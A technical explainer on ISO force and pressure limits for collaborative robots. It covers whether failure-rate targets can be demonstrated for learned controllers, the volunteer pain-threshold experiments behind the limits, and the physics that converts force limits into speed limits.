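# Contact force and pressure limits for robots that share space with people, and whether they can stand in for failure rates

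## Two ways to set a safety target for a robot

A contact limit is the highest force or pressure that a robot may apply to a given region of a person's body. Engineers use contact limits for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence, typically light arms that pass parts, drive screws or load machines. Designers of aircraft controls usually work to a failure-rate target instead, which is the maximum number of harmful events allowed per hour of operation. The choice matters more now that some robots run on a learned controller, also called a policy, which is a program trained from data or by trial and error to generate the robot's motion.

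Suppose a robot arm with a learned controller sorts parts on a bench across from a worker. The controller repeatedly computes a short run of target positions for the arm from camera images and a written instruction. The worker leans in to get a dropped screw just as the arm reaches across for a part, and the arm's wrist strikes the worker's forearm. No engineer programmed that reach, and none could have found it by reading the program beforehand, because the controller computed it from a very large set of trained numbers and one particular camera image.

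A regulator looking into the accident can ask how often such an accident happens or how much it can hurt someone. The regulator needs a long record of operation to answer the first question. Answering the second requires measuring how hard the arm hits and having some assurance that it cannot hit harder.

Both questions concern risk. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means physical injury or damage to health. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. A failure-rate target limits the probability of harm. It needs some threshold for what counts as harmful but doesn't limit severity above it, so one event per million hours could be a bruise or a fractured skull. A contact limit restricts severity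 but not frequency, so an arm that bumped the worker every ten minutes all day could still comply.

In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the ISO limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask whether a machine with a small but nonzero chance of doing harm can count as safe. They say ISO in practice treats it as safe if the risk is reduced to an acceptable level, which engineers express as a quantity they can enforce, such as a force, a speed or a distance.

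### What it takes to show that harm is rare

Suppose harmful events occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned controllers, gives the same bound for a series of robot trials with no failures.

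To support a claim of at most one harmful event per million hours, the tester therefore needs about three million hours without one. That is 342 years for a single robot running day and night, or 1,500 years for a robot that works one shift of 2,000 hours a year. A single harmful event raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A robot that only just met the target would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing three million hours without a harmful event. For a three-in-four chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about a tenth of the target.

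Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement typical of flight control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand.

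A target of one event per million hours is ten thousand times less demanding than that, and falls in the band that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Their conclusion that testing is infeasible therefore does not fully apply. A manufacturer with a thousand robots running around the clock would collect three million hours in 125 days, which is expensive but feasible for a large company.

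The robot must spend these hours working beside people, or a very good substitute for them, because a robot alone in a laboratory cannot strike anybody. Nobody yet knows the rate during this testing, and if it were one event per hundred thousand hours, about thirty people would be harmed over the full three million. A responsible tester would stop long before that, but would have learned from injuries that the robot fails the target.

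Published runs of learned controllers are nowhere near this scale. The STRANDS project, one of the longest deployments that Gao and colleagues list, ran its robots autonomously for a combined 104 days, or at most about 2,500 hours. If nobody was harmed in that time, the record would support a rate of at most about one harmful event per 800 hours. A robot running a newer policy, π*0.6, made espresso for 13 hours without a break. If nobody was harmed in those hours, they would rule out only rates above about one harmful event every four hours.

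The figures that robotics researchers usually report do not count harmful contacts either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines policy failure only by whether the robot completes its task. This suits its purpose of detecting failed attempts early, but by that measure the arm at the bench succeeds if it delivers the part after hitting the forearm, and fails if it harmlessly drops the part. A 99% success rate could therefore accompany almost any rate of harmful contact. Scoring from video does not solve the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, video does not show forces, and a reviewer needs separate sensor records to find an excessive one.

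### What the 3/n rule assumes

The rule rests on three assumptions, all of them problematic for a learned controller. The first is that conditions stay constant. Butler and Finelli assume a fixed probability of failure per input, and note that without this assumption the tester would have to estimate how the probability changes over time, which takes even more testing. Small changes in the surroundings can greatly affect a learned controller. In a test cited by Gao and colleagues, changing the camera viewpoint cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Those were failed tasks that put no one at risk, but it would be optimistic to expect the rate of harmful contact to stay the same after such a change. Someone who moves a camera bracket on the factory floor may unknowingly invalidate the earlier test results.

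The second assumption is that the hours of operation are independent. A thousand identical robots in similar cells may encounter nearly the same conditions, and three million hours would then provide far less evidence than the formula assumes. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), even slight correlation between test outcomes can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic if the assessor ignores it. Gao and colleagues give a similar warning about the 3/n bound for robot trials.

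Retraining breaks the third assumption, that the software does not change. Developers retrain a learned controller to add a task, fix a fault or use new data, and training can change all of its parameters at once. The result is a different program, so strictly its count of failure-free hours starts again at zero. A company that retrains every month would need more than four thousand robots, running nonstop, to re-establish a rate of one event per million hours for each version before the next one replaced it.

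This is arguably too strict, because the new version resembles the old one and some of the old evidence should carry over. Software engineers have tried to make that idea precise with reliability growth models, which estimate the failure rate of a program's latest version by extrapolating from the failures of earlier versions as bugs were corrected. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. According to the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

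The waiting time is less absurd at a robot's more modest target, but it still rests on the premise that each revision removes a fault and leaves the rest of the program alone. That premise fits a programmer correcting a line of code much better than it fits retraining. Even changes that involve no new training can surprise the people who make them. Gao and colleagues describe a policy, OpenVLA, whose developers stored its numbers at lower precision to save memory. At 4 bits per number, the robot succeeded 71.9% of the time, about the same as the original's 71.3%. At 8 bits, which is closer to the original, success fell to 58.1%. The developers attributed this to the 8-bit version running more slowly on their hardware, which made the arm's movements lag behind events. Few people would have guessed in advance that the original's test results could be carried over to the 4-bit version but not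 the 8-bit one.

### Limiting the blow instead

The regulator's other question, how much a contact can hurt, does not depend on that kind of record. If the arm cannot strike or press harder than a set amount, the worker who leans in at the wrong moment gets a bump of limited force, whatever the controller had computed. The limit also survives retraining, provided that the parts that enforce it sit outside the controller. (Those parts can fail too, and engineers do have to assess how often.)

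This way of working is called power and force limiting, and it allows the robot to touch people as long as every contact stays below the contact limits. ISO describes four ways for robots and people to work in a shared space, and Zanella and colleagues point out that this is the only one that accounts for physical contact. The main alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before that person can reach it. The remaining two are narrower. In one, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and in the other, it moves only as a person guides it by hand.

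Speed and separation monitoring aims to reduce the probability of a collision, ideally to zero, and depends on the sensors detecting the person in time. At the bench, the worker sits within the arm's reach all day, so the arm could hardly ever move. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep working at any speed that keeps the force and pressure of a collision within the limits.

A collision can have two phases, and those limits have to cover both. In the transient phase, which lasts half a second or less, the robot's moving arm hits the person's forearm, the tissue compresses and the impact force peaks. A quasi-static phase can follow, in which the arm keeps pressing. The limits are higher for the transient phase because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one.

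How much pressing follows depends largely on whether the forearm can move away. In a free contact, the forearm recoils, the relative speed drops and the encounter amounts to a push. In a clamped contact, something such as the edge of the bench holds the forearm in place, and the push becomes crushing. Standards writers also call these cases unconstrained and constrained. The robot arm's own controls can make a clamped contact worse. Many learned controllers output a target position, and a conventional control loop drives the joints there. A stiff loop pushes harder the further the robot arm is from its target. If the target lies on the far side of a trapped forearm, the motors keep pressing until the controller picks a new target or something else intervenes. Gao and colleagues note that stiff position control can produce excessive forces in this way, particularly when the contact develops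 faster than the controller updates.

### The standards

ISO first published the body-region limits in February 2016, in an informative annex to the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and noted that it expected the values to evolve. In February 2025 it issued a revised ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), which covers industrial robot applications and excludes consumer products and places open to the public. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of that standard kept the 2016 limits unchanged. Under the new text, only an application can be collaborative, not a robot in itself. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body, says work on a replacement for the 2016 document began on 23 June 2025. The replacement, ISO 15066-1, will deal with biomechanical thresholds and data. A year later ISO still listed it as an approved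 work item, an early stage before any committee draft, so the 2016 limits remain in use.

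## How the body-region limits were measured

ISO's 2016 limits cover 29 measuring points in twelve body regions, from the middle of the forehead to the calf muscle. Each region has one force limit, and each measuring point has its own pressure limit, where pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. The table shows eight of the regions. Its figures come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a design guide by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The guide lists the same values as ISO.

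| Region | Force when clamped (N) | Peak pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Multiplier for the transient phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |

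If the robot arm at the bench traps the worker's forearm, the limits allow it to press with up to 160 N, about the weight of 16 kilograms, and with up to 320 N during the transient phase. The limit does not double for the skull, forehead or face. DGUV also tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot does not reach people's heads, and never to let it touch the eyes or larynx.

Every contact has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. The pressure limit is usually reached first at edges and corners, where a modest force acts on very little skin. The force limit matters more for large or padded surfaces, which can put negligible pressure on the skin but still overstrain deeper tissue or knock the person over.

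### Where the three columns come from

The pressure limits mark the pain threshold and come from an experiment on volunteers in Mainz. The force limits mark the onset of injuries too slight for grade 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, took them from a survey of about 180 publications. So a robot that stays just within the limits might be close to causing pain, judged by pressure, and close to causing a slight injury, judged by force.

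DGUV traces the multiplier of two to a pair of older papers, one by Yamada and colleagues on pain tolerance (1997) and one by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. According to the guide, the literature supports a factor of at least two and usually more, so two seemed the cautious choice.

DGUV described both the forces and the multiplier as sufficiently conservative, but said further research on them was in preparation. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits preliminary because nobody had verified the survey data behind them.

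### The Mainz experiment

Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults, 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, of whom 40 were metalworkers. The probe was square, with rounded edges and a face of about 1.9 cm². A machine called an algometer pushed it into the skin with a force that rose by 5 N per second, or by 2 N per second at the temple, jaw muscle and neck muscle. Each volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became just noticeably painful, and the probe withdrew. The team repeated this three times at each of the 29 points, leaving out the chest muscle in women.

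An algometer measures force, so the team glued a thin film with 184 sensors over the probe to measure pressure. Pressure under a stiff square probe rises towards the edges and corners, but the film could not cover the corners. The team estimated the missing values by extending a straight line from the three nearest sensors on each side of a corner. They also multiplied the readings from the curved edges by up to 3.88 to correct for shear, then rescaled the whole pressure map so that its pressures added up to the force on the algometer. They took the highest value on the finished map as the peak pressure.

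This procedure could be unreliable when the film picked up very little pressure. In 310 of 8,420 presses, the pressures before rescaling accounted for less than 5% of the true force, and the team considered the resulting peaks implausible.

The team then ranked the volunteers' peak pressures at each point and reported several percentiles. At all 29 points, the pressure limit in the ISO document is the third quartile, rounded to the nearest ten.

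The same presses also gave force thresholds, which are much lower than ISO's force limits. The third quartile was 36 N at the abdomen, where the limit is 110 N, and 75 N at the thigh, where the limit is 220 N. The comparison is not quite fair, because a small square probe hurts at a lower force than a broad surface does, and the force limits matter mainly for broad surfaces. Still, ISO did not use these forces, the only ones the Mainz team measured, to set its force limits.

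### Three quarters of them were already in pain

The standard's pressure limit is the third quartile of the pain thresholds measured in Mainz, the value that three quarters of the results fall below. People with thresholds below the limit feel pain before the pressure reaches it, so about 75 of the 100 people tested were already in pain at the limit. A limit that kept three in four people free of pain, as the table could easily be misread to mean, would have to be set at the first quartile.

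The choice of percentile changes the limit considerably because pain thresholds vary so much between people. At the abdomen, the most sensitive tenth of the volunteers reported pain at 40 N/cm² or less. The first quartile was 53 N/cm², the median 84, the third quartile 143 and the 90th percentile 335. Moving the limit from the third quartile to the first would lower it from 140 to about 50 N/cm² at the abdomen and from 130 to about 70 on the forehead. Women's force thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's on average, so contact at a limit taken from the pooled results would hurt more women than men.

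No measurement could have settled which percentile to use. Muttray and colleagues published the whole range and left the standards committee to decide how to use it.

### A second experiment, with impacts

Behrens and colleagues, from the Fraunhofer institute IFF, the university in Magdeburg and the accident insurer BGHM, set out to replace the survey values with measured ones. They tested 28 of the 29 points, using 112 volunteers of working age in five groups. The physicians involved ruled out the neck muscle because a blow there might affect nerves that control essential bodily functions.

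The team measured clamping and impact separately. For clamping, they used a hand-cranked algometer that advanced at 1 mm per second until the volunteer released the load with a switch. For impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, which is about the range of a light robot arm's effective mass in a collision. The experimenter swung it into the body at a low speed, caught it on the rebound, and repeated the impact at speeds increasing in steps of 0.05 m/s (0.01 m/s for the head) until the volunteer said that the last blow had hurt. The team took the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one as the threshold. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

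Each device carried one of two contact bodies. The "semi-sharp" body, used to measure pressure limits, was an aluminium block with a 14 mm square face and rounded edges, the same design as the Mainz probe. The "blunt" body, used to measure force limits, was a foam disc 30 mm across. The experiment produced about 29,000 observations, and no volunteer suffered even a slight injury.

The team fitted a curve to each set of results, from which anyone can calculate the share of people in pain at a given load. The curve is a log-logistic distribution:

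F(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln y − β₀)/α))

Here y is the force or pressure, F(y) is the share of people whose pain threshold lies below y, β₀ sets the middle of the curve, and α sets how widely thresholds vary between people. For blunt clamping of the forefinger pad, β₀ is 4.61 and α is 0.37. The median threshold is e^β₀ = e^4.61, or about 100 N. At the 75th percentile, the odds of being in pain are three to one, which adds α × ln 3 to the exponent and gives e^(4.61 + 0.37 × 1.10), or about 151 N.

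ISO's force limit for the hand is 140 N. The natural logarithm of 140 is 4.94, which is 0.33 above β₀. Dividing by 0.37 gives 0.90, so F is 1/(1 + e^(−0.90)), or 71%. A robot pressing a fingertip at the permitted force would hurt about seven people in ten. For nine in ten to feel no pain, the limit would have to drop to about 45 N.

At many points on the body, men and women differed enough that the team added a second term, β₁, which shifts the curve for men. The published parameters for blunt clamping of the abdomen imply that a force of 110 N, ISO's limit, would hurt about 94% of men and 99% of women.

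### The proposed limits

Behrens and colleagues assumed a workforce of 70% men. They kept the 75th percentile because the standard's pressures already used it, so any differences from the standard do not come from a stricter limit on how many people may feel pain.

They propose a clamping limit of 60 N instead of 110 N for the abdomen, 60 N instead of 210 N for the shoulder joint, and 100 N instead of 160 N for the worker's forearm muscle. The proposed abdomen limit may still be a little high, because their published parameters give about 53 N for the assumed workforce and reach 62 N only for men alone. But the survey values were not too high everywhere. For the forefinger pad, palm, back of the hand and shin, the proposed limit is 150 N, slightly above the standard's 140 N for the hand and 130 N for the lower leg. This is somewhat reassuring, because a robot at a bench will probably trap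 hands most often.

On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in blunt impacts as in blunt clamping, and 2.8 times as much pressure in semi-sharp impacts as in semi-sharp clamping. A multiplier of two is a fair summary of those averages, but the ratio for blunt contact varied from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. For the deltoid muscle of the upper arm, the proposed limits are 100 N for clamping and 110 N for impact, while the standard allows 150 N for clamping and doubles it to 300 N for impact. The proposed impact limit is also lower than the standard's for the thigh (200 N against 440 N), but it is higher for the forefinger pad (390 N against 280 N).

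The standard's doubled limits are meant for free contact, but in all the impact tests the Magdeburg team strapped the body part in place so that the pendulum would hit the right spot. They argue that the pendulum's recoil makes the two cases comparable, though they concede that imitating free contact exactly would have required matching the pendulum's mass to each body part.

### The dispute over the Mainz pressures

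The two German experiments differ most in their pressure results. Eleven of the Magdeburg volunteers, who served as a control group, went through essentially the same clamping test as the people in Mainz, with the same shape of probe. Behrens and colleagues compared the 90th percentiles and found that the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as their own. At the abdomen, the pressure was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg.

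They also think that the Mainz figures are inconsistent. Soft tissue moulds around a probe and should spread the load fairly evenly. A pressure of 335 N/cm² over just one square centimetre of the probe would mean a force of about 335 N, but the Mainz team's own 90th percentile for force at the abdomen was 47 N. A very high peak at a corner could explain the difference, but the film had no sensors at the corners, so the team had to extrapolate the pressure there.

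On the forehead, where bone lies just under the skin, the two experiments nearly agree, at 176 and 164 N/cm². That pattern makes an error in the corner estimates a plausible explanation, though nobody has demonstrated it. The Magdeburg team had to fill in the same corners and fitted a smooth curve instead of a straight line. They began a computer simulation to check the result but ran out of money for it. All the proposed pressure limits for clamping are also based on only eleven people, and for the forefinger pad the 95% confidence interval around the 75th percentile runs from 43 to 155 N/cm².

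*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results from a larger experiment in Korea, which tested 90 men at 15 points with a probe of the same size. The third quartile of the men's pain thresholds was below the standard's limit at every point except the back of the hand. For the abdomen it was 91 N/cm², between the Magdeburg and Mainz values. On the thigh, the palm and the nerve at the elbow, every man's average threshold was below the limit. The highest average on the thigh was 182 N/cm², against a limit of 250.

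The Korean experiment should have produced higher pressures than the Mainz one, because it included no women and set its threshold at a stronger level of pain. The Mainz volunteers stopped at just noticeable pain, whereas Park and colleagues asked for a score of 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The Korean pressures were still lower, so the Mainz values are probably too high for the fleshy parts of the body. If so, more than three quarters of people would feel pain there at the standard's pressure limits.

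### How much pain people can bear

In a later Korean experiment, reported in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues clamped 40 healthy men in their twenties at all 29 points. They recorded the load when pain began, then kept increasing it until the volunteer could not bear any more or felt that continuing might injure him. They measured pressure with a small hard probe and force with a larger rubber-tipped one.

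The table compares their clamping forces with those in the standard and the Magdeburg proposals. All three columns of measured or proposed values refer to the 75th percentile.

| Point | Standard's force limit (N) | Behrens and colleagues, proposed limit (N) | Han and colleagues, pain onset (N) | Han and colleagues, maximum bearable (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 112 | 414 |
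| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 31 | 111 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 50 | 235 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 32 | 141 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 90 | 67 | 174 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 46 | 226 |
| Forefinger pad, dominant hand | 140 | 150 | 142 | 496 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 85 | 254 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 99 | 381 |

The two experiments agree closely on the forehead and the fingertip, but less well on the trunk and limbs, where the Korean men felt pain at roughly half the German forces. In both, pain began well below the standard's limit for most of the body. The limits generally lie between the force at which pain began and the most that people could bear, and in some places they are uncomfortably close to the upper end. The 180 N limit for the pelvic bone is slightly above the upper end, as three quarters of these healthy young men had asked to stop by 174 N.

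Measured thresholds also depend heavily on the shape of what hits the body. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), Han, Park and colleagues, including Behrens, swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men, without strapping the limb down. On the upper arm, the third quartile of the thresholds was 272 N with a cylinder of 40 mm radius and 168 N with a wedge whose edge had a 5 mm radius. Behrens and colleagues had found 115 N at the same place with their 30 mm disc, and the standard's doubled limit is 300 N.

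If force alone caused pain, these numbers should have been about the same. The 2024 team concluded that pressure matters too, even in contacts that a standard would judge mainly by force. A single force limit for the upper arm will therefore be too strict for some robot surfaces or too lax for others, so the standard also needs a pressure limit that works. The team tried to measure pressure, but discarded the readings because their sensor film did not cover the contact area evenly and was probably too slow to capture the brief peak.

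### Pain or injury

All these experiments measured pain, but many people would say that a safety limit exists to prevent injury. According to Muttray and colleagues, the accident insurers' early recommendations for collaborative robots permitted strain on the skin and underlying tissue as long as it caused no bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. The force column still reflects an injury criterion, though a much stricter one.

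Park and colleagues give two reasons why researchers later switched to measuring pain. Researchers had no accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and injuring volunteers to get them is hard to justify. Pain also comes before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anybody. Researchers can therefore use pain as a proxy for injury and measure it without doing much harm.

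The experiments mostly support this. In Mainz, 12,047 presses at the volunteers' own pain thresholds caused 16 small bruises, in ten people. None appeared after the first press at a spot, and all of them healed. No one was injured in Magdeburg. But pain is an imperfect warning. A 65-year-old woman in Mainz developed a bruise on the pelvis after two presses, of 14 N and 19 N, although the standard's limit there is 180 N. In ten of the 16 cases, every recorded press at the bruised spot was within the standard's limits for both force and pressure. However, repeated presses with a small square probe are a harsher test than one bump from a rounded robot arm.

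The argument also does not fully fit the limits ISO set. People reach their own pain threshold before they are injured, but a limit at the 75th percentile is above most people's threshold. For the most sensitive tenth of the Mainz volunteers, the abdominal pressure limit was at least three and a half times their own threshold. Whether such a load would injure them depends on how much more load it takes to cause injury than pain, and on whether people who feel pain early also bruise early. Han and colleagues defended the 75th percentile in their 2024 paper partly by citing how few mild injuries they had recorded. Their argument is reasonable, but it supports the limit as protection against injury and amounts to a concession that the limit gives little protection against pain.

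Behrens and colleagues cite early findings from other experiments on volunteers that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. They expect strict pain limits to make robots slow, and they call for a wider discussion of whether future standards should allow slightly more severe contact, up to the onset of injury.

Applying the factor of three to their own proposals gives a rough idea of how the existing limits compare with the forces that cause bruising. The abdomen would start to bruise at about 180 N when clamped and 270 N in an impact, both above the standard's limits of 110 N and 220 N. The shoulder joint would start to bruise at about 180 N and 300 N, both below the standard's 210 N and 420 N. So the existing force limits would probably allow pain without bruising on most of the body, but not everywhere.

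However, conclusions should not depend much on that factor. When Behrens and colleagues wrote in 2022, only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people. Behrens and others have since published a statistical model of impact injuries, but only for the hand and arm.

Han and colleagues propose basing limits on maximum bearable pain rather than the onset of pain, because robots could then work faster and because volunteers rarely suffered skin damage or lasting pain even at that level. The evidence is too weak to support this proposal. Most of the men still felt pain when a specialist pressed on the breastbone or the lowest neck vertebra one or two days later. The paper reports no skin or blood-vessel reaction of grade 3 or worse on its five-point scale, yet it includes a photograph labelled as a grade 3 reaction. The volunteers were also 40 healthy men in their twenties,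 a poor basis for deciding how much a whole workforce can tolerate.

Bearable pain is also as subjective as the onset of pain. Basing the limits on injury would at least give researchers something a doctor can see, although someone whom a robot bumps many times a day would reasonably care about pain too. The German insurers take an intermediate position. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* bases the permitted severity on either the pain threshold or the onset of swelling and minor bruising, depending on the collision risk in the application.

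DGUV has passed the newer measurements to the standards committees for the next revision. Until then, a manufacturer can still comply with the 110 N clamping limit for the abdomen, even though the Magdeburg model predicts pain in nearly everyone at that force.

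## From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can set the arm's speed before a collision but cannot directly set the force, which depends partly on what the arm hits. ISO's 2016 document therefore includes a formula that converts each force limit into a maximum speed.

To limit the force of a contact, the arm has to be slow enough before it touches somebody. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that robots which stop on contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force by much.

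### Two masses and a spring

The formula comes from a simple model of a collision, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. The robot is a single mass m_R, its effective mass at the point of contact. The body part is a second mass m_H. The tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k, the force needed to compress it by a given distance. The robot approaches at speed v and the body part is at rest. (If the person is moving too, v is the relative speed.)

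On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part forward. It keeps shortening as long as the robot is the faster of the two, and lengthens again once the body part is faster. The force therefore peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, v*. Momentum is conserved, so

m_R·v = (m_R + m_H)·v*, which gives v* = m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).

At that moment the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

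½·m_R·v² − ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*² = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores an energy of ½kx², or F²/(2k). If F is the contact limit, then U = F²/(2k) is the most energy that the tissue may store. Setting ½μv² equal to U gives the highest permitted speed:

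v = F/√(μk)

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square root of the tissue's stiffness, so tissue four times as stiff halves the permitted speed. Zanella and colleagues describe the speed in their text as inversely dependent on stiffness, but their equation has the stiffness, k, under a square root.

The standard's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the arm and the body part do not spring apart. Real collisions are rarely like that, but Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary. The force has already peaked by the time the tissue starts to spring back, so the rebound does not affect the limit.

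### A free hand and a trapped hand

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's table, which gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 gives the same mass for the hand. Suppose the arm at the bench has an effective mass of 12 kg and hits a hand that is free to move. The force limit for this impact is 280 N, twice the clamping limit of 140 N.

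μ = 12 × 0.6/12.6 = 0.571 kg

v = 280/√(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

A hand trapped against the bench cannot recoil, so the model treats it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass is then the robot's 12 kg, and the limit is 140 N.

v = 140/√(12 × 75,000) = 0.15 m/s

The arm may move about nine times as fast towards a free hand as towards a trapped one. A factor of two comes from the doubled force limit, and the remaining factor of 4.6 comes from recoil. At 1.35 m/s the arm carries 11 J of kinetic energy, but the tissue of a free hand stores only 0.52 J by the time the hand is moving with the arm. A trapped hand has to absorb all of the arm's energy, so the arm may carry no more than 0.13 J.

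In general, the ratio between the two speeds is 2√(1 + m_R/m_H), so it is largest for heavy robots and light body parts. The standard assigns the abdomen a mass of 40 kg, and the same robot's ratio there is only 2.3 because a torso hardly recoils before the force peaks.

Assuming that a trapped hand is free would be a serious mistake. In the model, an arm moving at 1.35 m/s hits a trapped hand with about 1,280 N. The force peaks about 20 milliseconds after the first touch, but Thumm and colleagues report that their robot took up to 100 milliseconds to react to a contact.

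The standard leaves room for this mistake. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in a paper also titled *ISO/TS 15066*, point out that the standard defines quasi-static contact in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part is trapped, and the other also requires that the force lasts for an extended time. An arm that traps a hand and springs back at once meets only the first. They quote a white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria, which suggests counting a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw. Zanella and colleagues add that the standard lowers the force limit for clamped contact but leaves the body part's mass in the formula unchanged.

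An engineer can therefore get four different speeds for the same arm and hand. The table's last column shows the peak force the model predicts if the hand turns out to be trapped.

| Reading of the standard | Force limit (N) | Hand mass in the formula | Permitted speed (m/s) | Peak force on a trapped hand (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free contact | 280 | 0.6 kg | 1.35 | 1,280 |
| Clamped, hand mass unchanged | 140 | 0.6 kg | 0.68 | 640 |
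| Clamped, but only briefly | 280 | infinite | 0.30 | 280 |
| Clamped | 140 | infinite | 0.15 | 140 |

The first two speeds are unsafe wherever the arm could trap a hand. The choice between the other two depends on whether the arm releases the hand after impact. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two commercial arms down onto a force sensor fixed to a table. The UR10e bounced off, while the KUKA iiwa kept oscillating against the sensor. The researchers suggest that the 280 N limit could apply to the UR10e and the 140 N limit to the KUKA iiwa.

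This seems reasonable, since the Magdeburg volunteers also tolerated more force in a brief impact than in slow clamping, even with the body part strapped in place. But it doubles the permitted speed because it assumes the arm will react after the collision, so that reaction has to be dependable.

### What the lower speed costs

Suppose the arm has to reach 60 cm across the bench to pick up a part. Not counting the time needed to speed up and slow down, the reach takes 0.4 seconds at 1.35 m/s and 4.1 seconds at 0.15 m/s. If the arm could trap a hand only in the last 10 cm above the bench, it could cover the first 50 cm at the higher speed, and the whole reach would take about one second. A designer who knows where the arm could trap a hand can therefore avoid most of the lost time.

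Zanella and colleagues calculated the loss for a lighter arm, the Franka Emika Panda. Their baseline was the average speed permitted towards a free hand, using an accurate value for the arm's mass in each posture. Allowing for a trapped hand cut that speed to 26% of the baseline, and also using the standard's rougher estimate of the mass cut it to 14%. (The baseline itself, 2.2 m/s, is too high. It corresponds to a clamping limit of about 200 N for the hand instead of 140 N, though the percentages do not depend on this.)

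If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to protect the most sensitive one. For the Panda, this means a limit of 0.10 m/s, based on a trapped face.

Thumm and colleagues measured how much safety limits slow a robot over whole tasks. They recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing similar work at a bench, then simulated a robot arm moving among them. A robot that stopped whenever someone was within 1.17 m of its base covered only 6.8% of the path it would have covered at full speed. A robot with a fixed cap of 0.25 m/s covered 38.5%. Their method, which tracks the person and slows the arm only as much as the possible contact requires, reached 92.6%. The low speeds are thus partly a result of not knowing where the person is.

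### How heavy a robot arm is

The robot's effective mass is the most disputed number in the formula. The standard estimates it as M/2 + m_L, half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus its payload, which gives one value for all postures and directions. Even so, Kirschner and colleagues put the effective mass of a UR10e at 10.9 kg, while Svarny and colleagues used about 15 kg for the same model, although theirs carried an extra 1.8 kg of protective skin.

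The more exact alternative is the reflected mass, which is the mass that someone would feel on pushing the arm at a given point in a given direction. Its formula is

1/m_u = uᵀ·J(q)·M(q)⁻¹·J(q)ᵀ·u

Here q is the set of joint angles and u is the direction of the push. The matrix M(q) describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration, and the Jacobian J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The right-hand side is the acceleration that a push of one newton produces, so a point that moves easily has a small reflected mass.

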